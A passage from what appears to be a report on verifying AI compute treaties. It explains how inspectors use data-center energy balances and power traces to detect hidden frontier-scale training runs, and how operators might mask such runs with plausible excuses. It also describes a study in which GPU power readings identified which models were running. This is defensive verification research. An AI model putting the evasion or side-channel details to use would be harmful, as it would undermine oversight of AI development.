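At European sites above 10 megawatts, the average ratio of total energy to the computers' energy was 1.21. At that ratio, a 1-gigawatt site's computers use about 7,240 gigawatt-hours a year. Servers would use about 73 gigawatt-hours for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. If the operator omitted that energy from the computing figure, the ratio would rise to 1.22, but a warm summer could have the same effect.

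An annual total also doesn't show the start and end of the run, which are often the best evidence of it. Because reports are filed months after the year ends, an inspector who visits in January 2027 would find the figures for 2025 in the database, but those for 2026 would not be due until May. The filed totals can still expose an operator that later rewrites its 2025 logs if the new logs don't add up to them.

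### What a power trace gives away

Operators have good reason not to hand over detailed readings. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a cloud customer could use power and temperature readings to identify the model of another customer sharing the same Nvidia chip. Nvidia's software can divide a chip's processors and memory between customers, but both can still see these readings for the whole chip.

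Researchers recorded a chip's power and temperature seven times a second, for two minutes at a time, while it ran one of 16 public models. They then trained software to recognise the patterns. The software identified the family of a language model with 95 percent accuracy and that of an image model with 91 percent. It could also detect features of a model's design, such as the number of processing layers. In the simplest tests, the power rose in steps, and models with more layers produced more steps. Nvidia responded that customers with sensitive work should disable these readings.

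The experiment does not show that a meter on a whole hall would reveal as much. The models were small, the software chose among known candidates, and the readings came from a single chip. Thousands of chips doing different work would blur the pattern. An inspector needs at least two readings a second to detect the rhythm of training, which is not far below the seven that were enough in the experiment. A meter slow enough to protect the operator would therefore be too slow to detect training. Measuring a whole hall instead of a rack protects the operator better.

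Even coarse totals can be sensitive. A competitor who saw that a data center drew 42 extra megawatts for 90 days could work out that the company had trained a model with roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. The parties therefore have to agree on how much of the record can leave the data center.

| What the inspector receives | What it reveals about the operator | What the inspector gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the readings | Nothing until someone opens the files | Any immediate check |
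| The result of an agreed test, run on site | Whether the site passed | The chance to notice something the test does not cover |
| Daily totals for each hall | When each hall was busy | The rhythm of the work |
| Raw readings, viewed on site under supervision | Possibly details of the models | Speed, since each check needs a visit |

A practical arrangement would use all four. Hashes and daily totals would go to the inspector routinely, a computer on the site would run the rhythm test and report only the result, and the raw readings would stay in the building, available if a test failed. Coolant readings could leave the building more freely than electricity readings, because the water takes many minutes to warm up and so smooths out faster changes. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors read instrument logs on site with the owner present, as IAEA inspectors do. The owner could also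 open a random sample of the inspector's devices to check that they do only what they are supposed to do.

Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code so they can make the correctly labelled recordings the test software needs. The parties should also agree on a fixed list of tests in advance, because an inspector who could ask unlimited yes-or-no questions about a trace could eventually reconstruct much of it.

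### Working through a failed balance

Suppose the inspector finds in January that the 1-gigawatt site drew an average of 42 megawatts more in May than its declared work should have taken, or 31 gigawatt-hours over the month. In April the difference was close to zero.

The inspector should secure the logs before asking any questions, because the operator would learn from a question about May which records matter. The inspector should then recheck the arithmetic, the meter labels and the calibration records. A faulty main meter could explain the discrepancy only if it read more than 4 percent too high, starting in May, and the electricity company's copy of the readings would then probably differ from the site's.

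Inspectors can easily rule out stored energy as the explanation for a month-long discrepancy. A battery that could run the site for four hours holds 4 gigawatt-hours, and the cooling water might hold another 0.2. Together they could explain a discrepancy lasting an afternoon, but only a seventh of the gap in May.

Unlogged maintenance is a more plausible explanation for a discrepancy. A 20-megawatt load bank left on for three days would use 1.4 gigawatt-hours, and a faulty chiller could waste power for weeks. Sub-meters would show whether the extra energy went to the cooling plant or the computers, and repair invoices might confirm the cause. The inspector can also ask the technicians. Baker and colleagues point out that employees may know something that contradicts a declaration without being aware of any violation.

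If maintenance does not explain the gap, the inspector narrows the balance area. Say the excess comes from three halls, each of which drew 50 megawatts instead of the expected 36 from 1 May to 29 July. The inspector then needs to request job records for only those three halls instead of all twenty. The operator replies that the three halls were answering users' requests in smaller batches to speed up the service, which used more energy per request.

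This could be true, and the inspector can test it by rerunning a random sample of the requests at the recorded batch sizes. If the measured energy raises the expected draw to 49 megawatts per hall, the explanation accounts for 39 of the 42 megawatts, and measurement error could account for the rest. If it raises the expected draw to only 38 megawatts per hall, 36 of the 42 remain unexplained. The batch sizes have to come from a log with a matching hash from May, because otherwise the operator could choose sizes that made the energy fit.

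If the electricity and heat measurements disagree, the inspector would investigate differently, because the jobs running on the chips cannot explain the discrepancy. The inspector would repeat the load-bank test, compare the result with the hall's baseline, and look for heat leaving by another route or power entering through an unmetered cable.

### Excuses and accusations

An alarm alone is weak evidence of cheating if few operators cheat. Imagine 100 sites, one of which hides a run that the test has a 67 percent chance of detecting. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the 99 honest sites produce about five false alarms a year, so any given alarm has only a 12 percent chance of being genuine. An inspector who accused operators after one alarm would usually be wrong, and operators would soon stop cooperating. If a second, independent test of the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the chance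 that the site is hiding a run rises to 64 percent.

Accepting every plausible explanation is just as dangerous, because a dishonest operator will learn which ones work. An operator that blamed inefficient inference for 9 gigawatt-hours a month could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in ten months without ever leaving a large gap. The inspector should close a case only when separate evidence supports the explanation, and should add any energy still in doubt to a running total. At Tokai, the innocent explanation for the missing plutonium was true, but confirming it meant recovering the material from the glove boxes.

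Baker and colleagues describe several responses between ignoring a discrepancy and declaring a violation. The inspector can ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from all parties, and then sample more heavily at the suspect site. If doubts remain, more people could examine the operator's declarations, starting with its own employees and ending with inspectors who read its code. In extreme cases, the inspector could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to deter an operator from committing many ambiguous violations that add up to a large one.

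These steps differ greatly in cost. At the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for each H100, switching off the whole example site would cost about $37 million a day, while rerunning 300 chip-hours would cost $600 in chip time. A job that used thousands of chips together would cost much more to rerun. Inspectors should normally try all the cheaper checks first, unless they have reason to think that a dangerous run is still under way.

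Missing records need their own rule. If an operator cannot produce the May files, the inspector may never learn whether they would have shown a hidden training run or a broken chiller. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as itself a violation. It could treat lost or altered files similarly, with a modest penalty for the first failure and a heavier one for a repeat. Operators could then be penalized for poor records without being accused of secret training, and anyone hiding a run would gain less by deleting files.
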